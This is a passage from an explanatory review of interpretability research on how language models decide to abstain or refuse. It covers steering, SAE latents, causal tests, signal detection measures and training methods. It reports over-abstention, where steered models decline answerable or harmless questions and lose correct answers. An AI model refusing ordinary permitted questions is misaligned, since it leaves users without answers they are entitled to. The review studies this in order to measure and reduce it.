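Son and colleagues also found that the overlap was uneven. Probes trained on safety refusals classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts correctly, where guessing gives 50%. They suggest that safety refusal depends more on the shared component. The probes may also have learned different cues. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts can succeed by detecting fictional names, which doesn't help it classify a harmful request about something real.

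In their account, a model first determines that it will decline, then determines the reason in its last layers. In those layers, the shared direction promotes words such as "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two directions separates words such as "based" and "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". A shared first stage would be consistent with the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which several other groups of features activate or inhibit. But probes trained on one kind of refusal already transferred unevenly to other kinds in early layers, so some information about the reason seems to be present well before the last layers.

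The wording of steered replies also suggests that the two kinds of declining share a common tendency but differ in the reason given. Lim and colleagues steered with each direction at the same layer and strength. The abstention direction produced replies about missing information or false premises 87% to 96% of the time, and the safety direction produced replies that they classified as safety refusals 96% to 100% of the time. Gemma declined the Cleopatra question, for example, on the grounds that answering would involve "sexually suggestive" content. The classification overstates the contrast because it counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "can't answer" as signs of a safety refusal even when the reply gave no safety reason.

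*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across eleven kinds of requests that models decline, including hate speech, incomplete requests and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for these kinds typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, yet steering along any of them made the model decline almost everything. The replies differed mainly in wording. For example, steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced reminders that it is not human.

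An SAE helped explain this, since the eleven kinds shared a small core of latents and each also had more specialised ones. The similarity in refusal rates is less informative, because the published comparison used steering so strong that every direction made Gemma decline at least 92% of both harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen 7B was an exception, since steering it with the direction for incomplete requests barely changed its refusal rate.

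Training may be able to change abstention without much effect on safety. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) compared the changes that abstention training and safety training would each make to Qwen3-4B's parameters, and found them nearly perpendicular (a cosine of −0.03). After abstention training, the model refused 98.4% of harmful requests, up from 93.8%, and no harmless ones. The cosine alone is weak evidence, since two unrelated changes to billions of parameters will usually be almost perpendicular, but the refusal rates measure the effect on safety directly.

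Interventions on internal states have had mixed results in changing abstention and safety refusals separately. Aaliyan found that an intervention that greatly reduced safety refusals left abstention about as common (82% before, 88% after). But Lim and colleagues found that suppressing abstention can weaken a model's safety refusals. A developer who changes how often a model abstains therefore needs to retest its safety, even if the internal directions for abstention and safety refusal are far apart.

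## Whether the model uses the signals that researchers find

When steering a feature changes how often a model abstains, it is tempting to conclude that the model ordinarily relies on that feature. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The feature separates questions the model can answer from questions it can't.
2. Strengthening the feature makes the model abstain more often.
3. The model therefore uses the feature when it decides whether to abstain.

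Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose a toy model has two features, F and G, and abstains whenever 0.1F + G is above 5.

| Question | F | G | 0.1F + G | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known name | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | Answers |
| Unknown name | 8 | 10 | 10.8 | Abstains |
| Known name, F steered to 100 | 100 | 0 | 10 | Abstains |
| Known name, F set to 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | Answers |
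| Unknown name, F set to 2 | 2 | 10 | 10.2 | Abstains |

F separates known from unknown names perfectly, but on ordinary questions it adds at most 0.8 to the total, so G always determines whether the model abstains. Steering F to 100 makes the model abstain only because that value is far beyond F's natural range.

Real experiments run the same risk, since both the entity steering in Gemma 2 and the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku were very strong.

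### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li split the argument into four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature differs between the two kinds of question | It separates them on new questions |
| Control | Changing the feature changes the behaviour | Steering works, and researchers report how far it goes beyond the natural range |
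| Sufficiency | The feature's natural values can produce the behaviour | Installation |
| Use | The behaviour depends on the feature's natural values | Removal or rescue |

In the toy model, F meets the standards for association and control but fails the other two. Setting F to 8 on a known name doesn't make the model abstain, and setting it to 2 on an unknown name doesn't stop the model from abstaining.

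Installation, removal and rescue all use values that the feature takes on real inputs. One of Che and Li's examples is a video game with a common name and a rare alias. A user can ask "What genre is Battlefield Play4Free?" or "What genre is BFP4F?" Gemma 2 2B answers more accurately when questions use common names, and its known-entity latent is also more active on them. Three tests could show whether the latent explains the difference in accuracy:

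- Installation copies the latent's value from the common-name question into the rare-name question. If accuracy rises, the latent's natural values can produce the gain.
- Removal copies the rare-name value into the common-name question. If accuracy falls, the model was depending on the latent.
- Rescue begins with a change in an earlier layer that lowers both the latent and the accuracy on the common-name question. The researchers keep that change in place but restore the latent in its own layer. If accuracy recovers, the earlier change was acting through the latent.

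Che and Li ran the installation test on 500 pairs of names. Using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 14.8). Installing only the latent's common-name value changed accuracy by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6), while copying the whole internal state at the same token and layer raised it by 10.6 points. The state at that token held nearly all of the advantage, but the latent accounted for at most about a seventh of it, so the latent isn't the main reason Gemma recalls more facts from common names. The test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the latent affects abstention.

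### The unknown-entity latent within its natural range

For abstention, both premises of the argument hold. The published latents separate known from unknown names, and steering raised abstention from 33% to 79% in Che and Li's replication. The counting method explains part of the gap between 79% and the original "almost 100%". When Che and Li applied the original search for common phrases to the same steered replies, 92% counted as abstentions.

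They then measured how much the steering had raised the latent's activation. Without steering, its activation at the end of an unknown name had a median of 4.8 and a maximum of 31.7 across 400 questions. Steering at a strength of 400 raised it to about 118. The increase is about 113 rather than 400 because the SAE's encoder and decoder use different weights.

Next, they set the latent to fixed values at the last token of the name and left every other token alone.

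| Value of the latent | Abstention on 400 questions about unknown names |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 49.0% |

The edit that used the natural value changed abstention by 1.5 points (−1.2 to 4.2). It raised the median activation by almost 11, more than twice the average difference between known and unknown names in Che and Li's later tests (4.6). Stronger natural values at the end of the name therefore have at most a small effect on abstention.

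Che and Li tested natural values of this latent only at the name, so such values could still have an effect at other tokens. Setting the latent to 117.8 at one token added 12 points, while the published steering, which continued from the name to the end of the prompt, added 46. The two experiments used different samples of questions, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of the steering effect arises after the name.

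To check that an edit within the natural range can change behaviour at all, the researchers also edited a direction fitted on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they told Gemma to answer or to refuse. Setting the state's projection onto this direction to its average on the refusal prompts raised refusals by 29 points (18 to 39) on 100 new prompts, so natural values can have large effects. The comparison with the unknown-entity latent is loose because the researchers edited this direction at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins.

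### Exchanging values between known and unknown names

The most direct test of the latents exchanges their values between questions. Che and Li matched 148 known names with 148 unknown names of the same type, such as two films. Gemma abstained on 30.4% of the known names and 58.1% of the unknown ones, a natural difference of 27.7 points. They express each result as a share of that difference:

installation = rise in abstention on known names / natural difference

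removal = fall in abstention on unknown names / natural difference

Giving known names the unknown-entity latent's value from their unknown partners raised abstention by 3.4 points, so the installation share is 3.4/27.7, or 0.12.

| Latent | Installation (95% interval) | Removal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Known-entity | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) |

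These figures rule out the natural values of either latent at this token as the source of most of the difference in abstention, but the latents could still contribute to it. With only 148 pairs, the intervals include an installation share of a third for the unknown-entity latent and a removal share of more than a third for the known-entity latent. Che and Li did not run the rescue test on either latent, so the model could also use them more than the removal shares suggest.

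### Opposite patterns in Llama and Gemma

A single latent might fail these tests because the SAE has split familiarity across many latents. Che and Li therefore repeated the tests using the difference in means between unknown and known names, at the same token, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For the rescue test, they first moved the state of unknown names towards the average for known names in an earlier layer. The table gives the share of questions on which each model abstained.

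| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B (400 pairs) | Gemma 2 2B (148 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Known names | 30.0% | 30.4% |
| Known names, unknown value installed | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Unknown names | 74.8% | 58.1% |
| Unknown names, known value installed (removal) | 71.8% | 41.2% |
| Unknown names, earlier layer changed | 62.3% | 43.2% |
| Unknown names, earlier layer changed, direction restored | 65.5% | 44.6% |

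In Llama, giving a known name the value that the direction naturally has on unknown names was almost enough to make the model treat it as unknown, but removing that value from unknown names made little difference. In Gemma, removing it eliminated more than half of the natural difference between known and unknown names, while adding it to known names had a much smaller effect.

Backup pathways could produce such patterns. Suppose a model has two signals for an unfamiliar name, and researchers edit only one. If either signal is enough to cause abstention, installing one will work, but removing one will change nothing because the other still operates. If abstention requires both signals, removing one will stop it, but installing one will not cause it. In the rescue test, if the change in the earlier layer turns off both signals, restoring one will bring back abstention in the first case but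 not in the second.

| | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal is enough | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both signals are necessary | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama direction | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Gemma direction | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

Removal and rescue can each miss a signal that the model uses, so Che and Li measure use by the larger of the two. Gemma's results resemble the case in which both signals are necessary. Llama's installation and removal results resemble the case in which one signal backs up the other, but its rescue share is lower than expected for a simple backup. This may be because the change in the earlier layer, which lowered abstention by only 12.5 points, was too weak to turn off the other signals. Che and Li also note that later components can compensate for an edit, which would make the removal and rescue results too low.

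The Llama result shows that a direction's natural values can be enough to cause abstention even though the model barely depends on them at the edited token, so sufficiency does not establish use. In Gemma, removing the difference-in-means direction eliminated 61% of the natural difference, so some information at the end of the name evidently does affect abstention. The two published latents capture only a little of that information, so their weak results do not show that the model ignores it.

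### Where and how researchers make the edit

Editing a signal at one token may understate how much the model uses it if the model carries the signal at many tokens. In Gemma, setting the projection onto Che and Li's direction for instructed refusals to zero at one token and layer lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing the direction at every token and layer lowered them by 45. The first test alone might suggest that Gemma hardly uses this direction. Llama's removal share of 0.07 may also be an underestimate for this reason.

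Editing everywhere has the opposite weakness, since it can disrupt unrelated computations and no longer shows where the model uses the signal.

As an example of features that do well on these tests, Che and Li used 147 SAE features that Marks and colleagues had linked to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small model. These features help the model prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". On new nouns, the shares were 0.95 for both installation and removal, and 0.88 for rescue. The tests can therefore give high results, although grammatical number in a tiny model is much simpler than deciding whether to abstain.

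Those figures come from adding the desired change in each feature along its SAE direction. When the SAE encodes the edited state again, the features don't have exactly the intended values. Che and Li also tried a method that matched those values almost perfectly, and it did worse, with shares of 0.80 for installation and 0.56 for rescue. Later layers read the residual stream, not the SAE's activations, so an edit can match the intended feature values more closely but be less faithful to the model's own computation. Copying a natural value also doesn't guarantee a natural state, because the rest of the state still comes from a different question.

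### Detecting an invented name and declining the question

Galeone and colleagues compared the direction used to detect a problem with the direction that changes the reply. Identical directions would have a cosine of 1. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, where a probe perfectly distinguished invented entities from real ones, the cosine between a detection direction and a refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees.

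The researchers built both directions from the model's output matrix, which has a row of numbers for each token. Adding a token's row to the model's final state makes that token more likely. Each direction is the average row for one list of words minus the average row for another.

| Direction | Words it promotes | Words it suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
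| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The researchers picked these words by hand, and the overlap between the lists affects the cosine. "I" and "The" play the same role in both directions, while "It" plays opposite roles. If all the rows had the same length and were at right angles to one another, the three shared words alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Real rows don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the overlap could explain most of the 0.12. It could also help explain why the cosine was similar in three other models (0.13 to 0.20), since the researchers used the same words for all of them.

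The difference in means between invented and real entities doesn't depend on word lists. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and steering with it made Gemma decline less often. So a direction that detects invented names can't always be used to increase abstention. Removing Che and Li's difference in means from the same model did lower abstention, but they took it from the last token of the name and compared known with unknown real entities. Galeone and colleagues took theirs from the last token of the prompt.

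A low cosine can't show whether the model uses a signal. Galeone and colleagues also found a low cosine for output format when they derived the detection direction from internal states. Yet steering could completely switch the behaviour they tested, which was whether Gemma wraps JSON, a data format, in code markers. Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about an invented entity, despite a cosine of 0.20. The researchers conclude that the cosine does not predict how easily steering can change a behaviour.

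They next tried to connect detection with refusal by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

new direction = cos 15° × detection + sin 15° × refusal

Here "refusal" means only the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction. The new direction gives detection a weight of 0.97 and refusal a weight of 0.26, so it is still mostly detection. The researchers added it to layers 20 to 25 with a strength of 15, about a fifth of the length of the state.

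| Questions | Declined without steering | Declined with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with obviously invented names | 40% | 73% |
| 30 with subtler inventions | 13% | 60% |
| 55 about real entities | 0 of 55 | 1 of 55 |

The rise on subtle inventions is large, from 4 of 30 questions to 18 (60%), but the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 60% is about 42% to 75%. The names may also have revealed that some of these questions were about invented things. One question was who signed the Treaty of Valmora, and "Valmora" looks invented.

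It is also doubtful that the rotation caused the improvement, because Galeone and colleagues compared the rotated direction with no steering, not with the unrotated direction. On the 20 invented entities they used to choose the angle, Gemma declined 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the rotated one. The unrotated direction promotes words such as "Unfortunately", so it already pushes the model towards starting a refusal.

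The result does rule out the possibility that Gemma gives false answers because its late layers treat invented and real entities alike. The same steering turned many replies about invented entities into refusals but left almost all replies about real ones unchanged. Gemma's internal state must therefore have differed between the two groups in a way that could affect the output, perhaps because Gemma was already closer to refusing to answer about the invented ones.

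### Signals that reach the output too weakly

A model might also use a signal but give it too little weight to change the reply. Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied this possibility in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. In the paper's first version, released in March as *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, they argued that models detect their uncertainty but that this detection is only weakly coupled to the output.

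In that version, they computed the difference in means between questions with simple factual answers and questions likely to cause hallucinations. They then moved the state slightly along this direction and measured how much the probabilities of the next token changed:

sensitivity = change in the output probabilities / (size of the push)²

Steering can push the model's state far beyond its natural range, but sensitivity has the opposite problem because it describes only very small pushes. A low sensitivity therefore doesn't imply that the natural difference between factual and impossible questions has little effect on the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sensitivity on impossible questions was 0.076, and the average states for the two kinds of question were 7.5 apart. As a rough extrapolation, if the change in output keeps growing with the square of the push, a push of 7.5 would change the output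 by 0.076 × 7.5², or about 4.3, which is very large on the scale used.

Another weakness is that the direction could partly reflect the style of the questions. The factual set included "What is the capital of Greece?", while the impossible set included "What was George Washington's TikTok username?" and "How much does it cost?" Ruscio and Thompson also wrote that instruction tuning made this sensitivity collapse, but in their table it rose from 0.049 in the base Llama 3.2 3B to 0.459 in the chat model on questions likely to cause hallucinations. The first version is therefore weak evidence for a general failure to act on uncertainty.

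The revised paper has a narrower focus, on the correct answer instead of the model's uncertainty. It tests whether researchers can still read the right answer from a model's middle layers when the model gets a fact wrong. The tests used PopQA and eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. A trained probe scored the first token of the right answer above similar wrong answers in 27% to 31% of failures. A control probe trained on shuffled labels did so in 10% to 15%, so the readable answers are not all due to chance.

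Ruscio and Thompson then changed the final state so that it supported the right answer as strongly as in a typical success. This made the right first token the top prediction in 83% to 92% of failures, but the complete answer was right in only 31% to 38%. The edit requires knowing the answer, so it can't correct a model in practice. It shows that changing the state this way can be enough to produce the right token, but not that the model normally uses the signal. Failures where the answer was readable inside the model were no easier to repair than other failures that started with a similar margin. Being able to read an answer inside a model therefore doesn't show that the model was close to giving it.

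Ruscio and Thompson tested whether the model uses the signal by removing it. Removing the direction for the right answer from a middle layer lowered that answer's score relative to its rival's by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. The readable signal was therefore affecting the output, but a stronger competing signal outweighed it. Ruscio and Thompson say they still need to recheck how they selected the cases for this test. They also report that an earlier version of the work normalised the final state twice, which distorted several figures and one conclusion.

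Work on unanswerable questions supports the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin between answering and abstaining that separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, though the models still leaned towards answering many unanswerable ones. A small classifier that they trained on the outputs of the components involved was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than decisions based on the margin. This suggests that the model loses useful information from the components when it adds their contributions together. Some of the gain may come from a better threshold, since the classifier learned from labelled examples and the margin's cut-off was fixed at zero.

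Multiplying the answer-promoting components by 10 almost eliminated abstention on answerable questions, but multiplying the abstention-promoting components by as much as 1,000 barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered. The selection method may explain part of this difference. It labelled a component as abstention-promoting if switching it off helped the margin separate answerable from unanswerable questions, so it tended to select components that push towards abstention on answerable questions.

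### Small pushes that change abstention

Small edits to a model's internal state can change how often it abstains. Kumaran and colleagues greatly changed Gemma 3 27B's abstention rate by steering its confidence with edits of at most 6% of the length of its internal state.

However, the length of the state is a poor guide to the natural range. Much of a state can be the same from one question to the next, so the variation along any one direction may be tiny compared with the state's length. If a state has a length of 100 and its projection onto a confidence direction ranges from −2 to 2 on ordinary questions, a push of 6 moves the projection outside that range for every question. Galeone and colleagues completely changed Gemma's output format with a push of only 0.6% of the state's length.

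The confidence experiment therefore gives stronger evidence of control than the entity experiments do, because its results are less likely to come from general damage caused by a huge edit. To show that the model uses the signal, researchers would still have to replace the projections of low-confidence questions with those of matched high-confidence questions and find that the model abstains less. If abstention stayed the same and no backup signal was masking the steering vector's role, the vector would be like F in the toy model, which can change the reply but doesn't normally determine it.

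## What steering does to wrong answers and to correct ones

A developer may not care whether a model normally relies on a feature, as long as steering with it improves the replies. A lower hallucination rate doesn't prove an improvement, because a model that abstains on every question never hallucinates. Steering can lower the rate by making the model more likely to abstain on every question, which also reduces the number of correct answers, or by making it better at recognizing which questions it can answer.

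### Criterion and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two effects. Suppose a model gives every question a doubt score and abstains when the score is above a threshold. The scores of known questions form one bell curve, and those of unknown questions form another of the same width, further to the right. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses both to measure how well models judge when to act. For abstention, the formulas are:

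d′ = z(abstention on unknown) − z(abstention on known)

c = −½ × [z(abstention on unknown) + z(abstention on known)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(16%) is about −1, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A high c means the model abstains only when its doubt is high.

| Invented example | Abstained on unknown | Abstained on known | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
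| Before steering | 40% | 4% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Abstains more readily | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| Tells the questions apart better | 80% | 4% | 2.59 | 0.45 |

Both kinds of steering reduce the share of unknown questions that the model answers from 60% to 20%. But steering that only makes the model abstain more readily also makes it withhold 21 more answers per 100 known questions. A d′ of 1.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.86, and a d′ of 2.59 to 0.97. The criterion also changes in the last row, even though the threshold stays in the same place relative to the known questions. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which shifts when the unknown curve moves away.

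*AgentAbstain* (2026) applied these measures to AI agents, using tasks that an agent should either carry out or decline. Between two generations of DeepSeek models, d′ hardly changed (1.27 to 1.32), while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76. These values imply that abstention fell from about 56% to 46% on tasks the agent should decline, and from about 13% to 8% on tasks it should carry out. The newer model was more willing to act, but about as good at telling the two kinds of task apart. Either fall in abstention, taken alone, could be mistaken for a change in that ability, with the first suggesting it had got worse and the second that it had improved.

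If later layers respond in proportion to steering, adding the same vector on every question raises all the doubt scores equally, which leaves d′ unchanged. Amplifying the doubt score doesn't raise d′ either, because the questions stay in the same order and moving the model's threshold could have produced the same result. To raise d′, an intervention has to add information that the model's decision was not using. Such information seems to exist, since Lavi and colleagues found directions that detected unanswerable questions better than the models' replies did.

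Strong steering can also lower d′. In Lavi and colleagues' experiments, d′ was only 0.2 under the strongest steering towards abstention, which made the model decline nearly every question, and 1.2 under the strongest steering towards answering.

### A strong effect that made answers worse

Abstention rates don't show whether the remaining answers are correct, which matters in Vicentino's experiment on Qwen3.6-27B. After steering with the single best latent failed to improve the model's decisions about when to decline, Vicentino ablated 200 latents at once, or 0.3% of the SAE's dictionary. The effect differed from that of ablating 200 random latents by 4 to 8 standard deviations, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

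However, Claude's grading of the replies showed that the ablation had caused hallucinations. On known entities, wrong answers rose from 62% to 77% and correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The remaining replies, presumably mostly abstentions, fell from 30% to 23%. A researcher who counted only abstentions might have called this drop in over-abstention an improvement. Vicentino concludes that beating a random control is necessary but not sufficient to show that an intervention improves calibration.

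Before the ablation, the model answered correctly for only 8% of the supposedly known entities, so there were few correct answers to lose. This limits what the experiment can show about the ablation's effect on correct answers. The loss might be larger or smaller for entities that the model knows well.

### The same push on every question

Ferrando and colleagues used the same vector and strength for every question in their entity steering. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025), in *Where Confabulation Lives*, did the same with a direction for confabulation, meaning the invention of facts about unknown things. They wrote 1,510 prompts in eight categories, including celebrities, proteins, airports, medicine and law. About half the prompts concerned real things and half invented ones.

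They recorded the state of Llama 3 8B at the last token of each prompt, in layer 14 of 32. They then used sparse principal component analysis, which describes the main variation among the states with patterns that each involve only some of the numbers in a state. They computed the difference between the two groups in this simplified form, rather than taking a plain difference in means, and converted it back into a direction.

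The direction seems to depend on the question as well as the name. A classifier trained on requests for short biographies was 94.2% accurate on the other categories. When it was trained on requests for the last letter of the same names, its accuracy fell to 50.3%, no better than guessing. An unfamiliar name therefore produces the signal at the end of the prompt only when the model needs facts about it.

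The researchers steered the model in every category with one direction taken from the celebrity prompts. When asked about the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", an invented disease, the unsteered model listed headaches, facial pain and numbness. When steered against confabulation, it replied that there was no such disorder. Confabulation fell as the steering became stronger, while replies about real things stayed mostly intact at moderate strengths. At extreme strengths, the model began to say it did not know about real things either.

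Ardoin and colleagues infer that factual answering is more robust to steering than confabulation, but the same pattern would appear if steering only moved the model's threshold for abstaining. Suppose a model abstains on 40% of questions about invented things and 0.1% of questions about real ones.

| Shift in every doubt score | Abstained on invented | Abstained on real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.1% |
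| 1 standard deviation | 77% | 1.8% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99.7% | 46% |

d′ is the same in all three rows. The real things seem robust at first only because their scores start far below the threshold. The results therefore show a useful range of steering strengths, but not that the model became better at telling real things from invented ones.

It is also unclear how many answers stayed correct under steering, because the language model that judged replies about known things was instructed to check whether they contained some information about those things, not whether the information was right. One reply that the paper presents as factual puts traffic at Dubai's airport at over 400,000 passengers a day, but the airport's 92 million passengers in 2024 average about 250,000 a day. Steering could therefore have made the model less accurate about known things without the judge detecting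 it.

Very strong steering also made some replies incoherent. For the same reduction in confabulation, the sparse direction caused less incoherence than a difference in means did. Steering worked in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger one lost fewer replies about real things. It also worked in Falcon-Mamba 7B, which has no attention heads, so such steering can't work only by reducing attention to the name, the effect Ferrando and colleagues observed in Gemma and Llama.

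### Choosing when to steer

A fixed steering strength is too high for some questions and too low for others. *To Steer or Not to Steer?* (Hedström, Amoukou et al., 2025) introduced MERA, which optimises the steering direction and calibrates when and how strongly to steer. MERA abstains when it can't make a correction with confidence, which seems to mean that it leaves the model's state alone, not that the model declines to answer, so it is mainly a way to correct errors. Hedström and colleagues report that MERA improved on baselines without degrading performance, and that it can improve other steering methods.

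Steering can only correct an answer if the model has the right one stored. Otherwise, steering can at best make the model abstain. *HACK* (2025) separated hallucinations on facts the model knew from those on facts it didn't. Steering the attention heads corrected some of the first kind but not the second. It also reduced accuracy by up to 7% on questions the model had been answering correctly. Steering the residual stream did enough damage to cancel the benefit.

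Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, used a model's abstention features to decide how strongly to steer it towards abstaining. They tested this mainly on LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, which answers questions about images. To find the features, they built multiple-choice questions with an "Unanswerable" option. They made some of these unanswerable by pairing them with the wrong image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or deleting the right option.

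They kept only the unanswerable questions on which the model chose "Unanswerable" and the answerable ones that it got right. From these they selected three SAE latents that were more active before abstentions and three that were more active before answers. The steering adds the first group's directions and subtracts the second's:

x → x + g × α × (v_abstain − v_answer)

Each v is the sum of three directions, each scaled to length 1, α is the maximum strength, and g is a gate between 0 and 1. g is larger when the abstention latents are more active. If α is 5, a question with a gate of 0.9 gets a push of 4.5 along each direction, and one with a gate of 0.1 gets a push of 0.5. The method applies the push while the model reads the prompt, but not while it generates the reply.

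On UNK-VQA, a set of questions about images, this raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3%, but correct answers to answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. If the two kinds of question are equally common, the model gained about three justified abstentions for each correct answer it lost.

A simpler intervention helps separate sensitivity from the criterion. Hasanov and colleagues added a constant to the score of the "Unanswerable" option, which makes the model choose it more readily without giving it new information. The model then abstained on 43.3% of unanswerable questions, and its share of correct answers was 31.2%. Gated steering left almost the same share of correct answers, but abstention on unanswerable questions was 7 points higher, which suggests that steering used some information that the model's output had not reflected.

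The advantage over other methods is smaller. Hasanov and colleagues compare methods by the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is low if either is low. Dr. No scored 38.7, while steering with raw directions instead of SAE latents scored 38.2. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and rejecting the answer if its confidence was low, scored 37.3.

The simpler intervention also gave an odd result on another test, where the question did not fit the image. Abstention fell from 78.1% to 59.3%, although adding a constant in favour of "Unanswerable" should never make a model choose it less often. Tuning may have produced a negative constant, or the model's replies may have been scored differently for the baseline. Either would make small differences between the methods less reliable.

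Hasanov and colleagues also tested the method on text with Qwen3.5-2B, using latents from synthetic maths problems. On other maths problems, steering raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 71.0% to 88.2%, while correct answers to answerable ones fell only from 71.3% to 69.2%. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, steering gave a slightly worse harmonic mean than no intervention (59.9 against 61.1). The latents capture the model's state before it starts to answer, and the researchers suggest that some of these questions only prove unanswerable once the model tries to combine the facts.

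### Training the effect into the weights

Steering has to run with every reply. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, built its effect into the model's parameters instead, in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question. Label it known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and discard the rest.
2. Compute the difference in means between unknown and known questions at one layer. For each unknown question, set a target state further in the unknown direction. For each known question, set one further in the known direction.
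3. Train one part of that layer to produce the target states, by minimising the squared distance between the actual states and the targets.

If the known questions average 0 along the direction and the unknown ones average 1, then with a steering strength of 2 their targets average −2 and 3. Unlike uniform steering, this moves the two groups in opposite directions. During training, labels determine which way each state should move, but new questions have no labels. CASAL can therefore raise d′ only if the layer learns to use information already in its input.

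The table compares CASAL, Dr. No, Vicentino's ablation, and the abstention instruction that Hasanov and colleagues used as a baseline. Arrows show the change from the unmodified model, and "known" includes answerable questions. CASAL's abstention rate on unknown questions is calculated as 100% minus the published hallucination rate, so it is slightly too high if some guesses were right. CASAL's researchers trained it on one part of TriviaQA or PopQA and tested it on another.

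| Method and test | Abstained on unknown | Abstained on known | Right answers per 100 known | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASAL, TriviaQA | 49% → 68% | 8% → 12% | 88 → 80 | 1.39 → 1.65 |
| CASAL, PopQA | 26% → 77% | 18% → 19% | 75 → 68 | 0.25 → 1.60 |
| CASAL, photos of food | 28% → 67% | 14% → 25% | 66 → 67 | 0.49 → 1.09 |
| Dr. No, UNK-VQA | 33% → 50% | – | 38 → 32 | – |
| Dr. No, maths | 71% → 88% | – | 71 → 69 | – |
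| Instruction, UNK-VQA | 33% → 94% | – | 38 → 6 | – |
| Instruction, maths | 71% → 82% | – | 71 → 68 | – |
| Vicentino's ablation | – | – | 8 → 0 | – |

The figures for right answers under CASAL are also calculated. Yang and colleagues report 90.4% accuracy and a 25.4% refusal rate on the known food questions after training. These add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy must exclude the questions the model declined. Multiplying 90.4% by the 74.6% it answered gives about 67 right answers per 100 known questions.

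On PopQA, CASAL clearly improved the model's sensitivity, since abstention on unknown questions tripled while abstention on known ones barely changed. The improvement was much smaller on TriviaQA, where much of the extra abstention came from a lower criterion for abstaining. On both tests, CASAL also reduced correct answers by 7 or 8 per 100 known questions, mainly because the model gave more wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly. d′ does not reflect this loss because it is calculated only from abstention rates.

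These results probably overstate how well CASAL would work on ordinary questions, because discarding every question the model got right four to six times out of ten removes the hardest cases. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also tries to draw a more precise boundary, using the model's internal beliefs to build its training data, whereas ordinary abstention training labels questions only by whether the model answers them correctly.

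Yang and colleagues report an even larger improvement when they trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA, the question set built by Ferrando and colleagues. Hallucinations fell from 50.7% to 11.7%. The size of this improvement is uncertain, however, because the baseline hallucination and accuracy figures in that comparison are identical to those for TriviaQA, and another table in the paper gives EntityQA a baseline accuracy of 88.6% instead of 95.8%.

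With 640 training examples, CASAL matched or beat two standard training methods that used 12,800, and it needed about a thirtieth of the computation per token. The two methods were supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse replies. DPO led to more over-abstention than CASAL on all three datasets, but its higher accuracy on PopQA meant it gave slightly more right answers there, about 71 per 100 known questions compared with 68 for CASAL.

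CASAL and ordinary steering led to similar hallucination rates on unknown questions, but CASAL kept more of the model's accuracy on known ones. Scores on general tests of knowledge, maths and science hardly changed. CASAL also reduced hallucinations in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through only some of its parts. All the hallucination tests used short factual questions, and Yang and colleagues leave long answers and reasoning models to future work.

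### Internal signals as training rewards

Internal signals can also guide training without specifying what the model's internal state should be. In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that earned high rewards. Checking every claim in a long answer by web search is slow and expensive, so in *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to calculate the rewards when they trained Gemma 3 12B.

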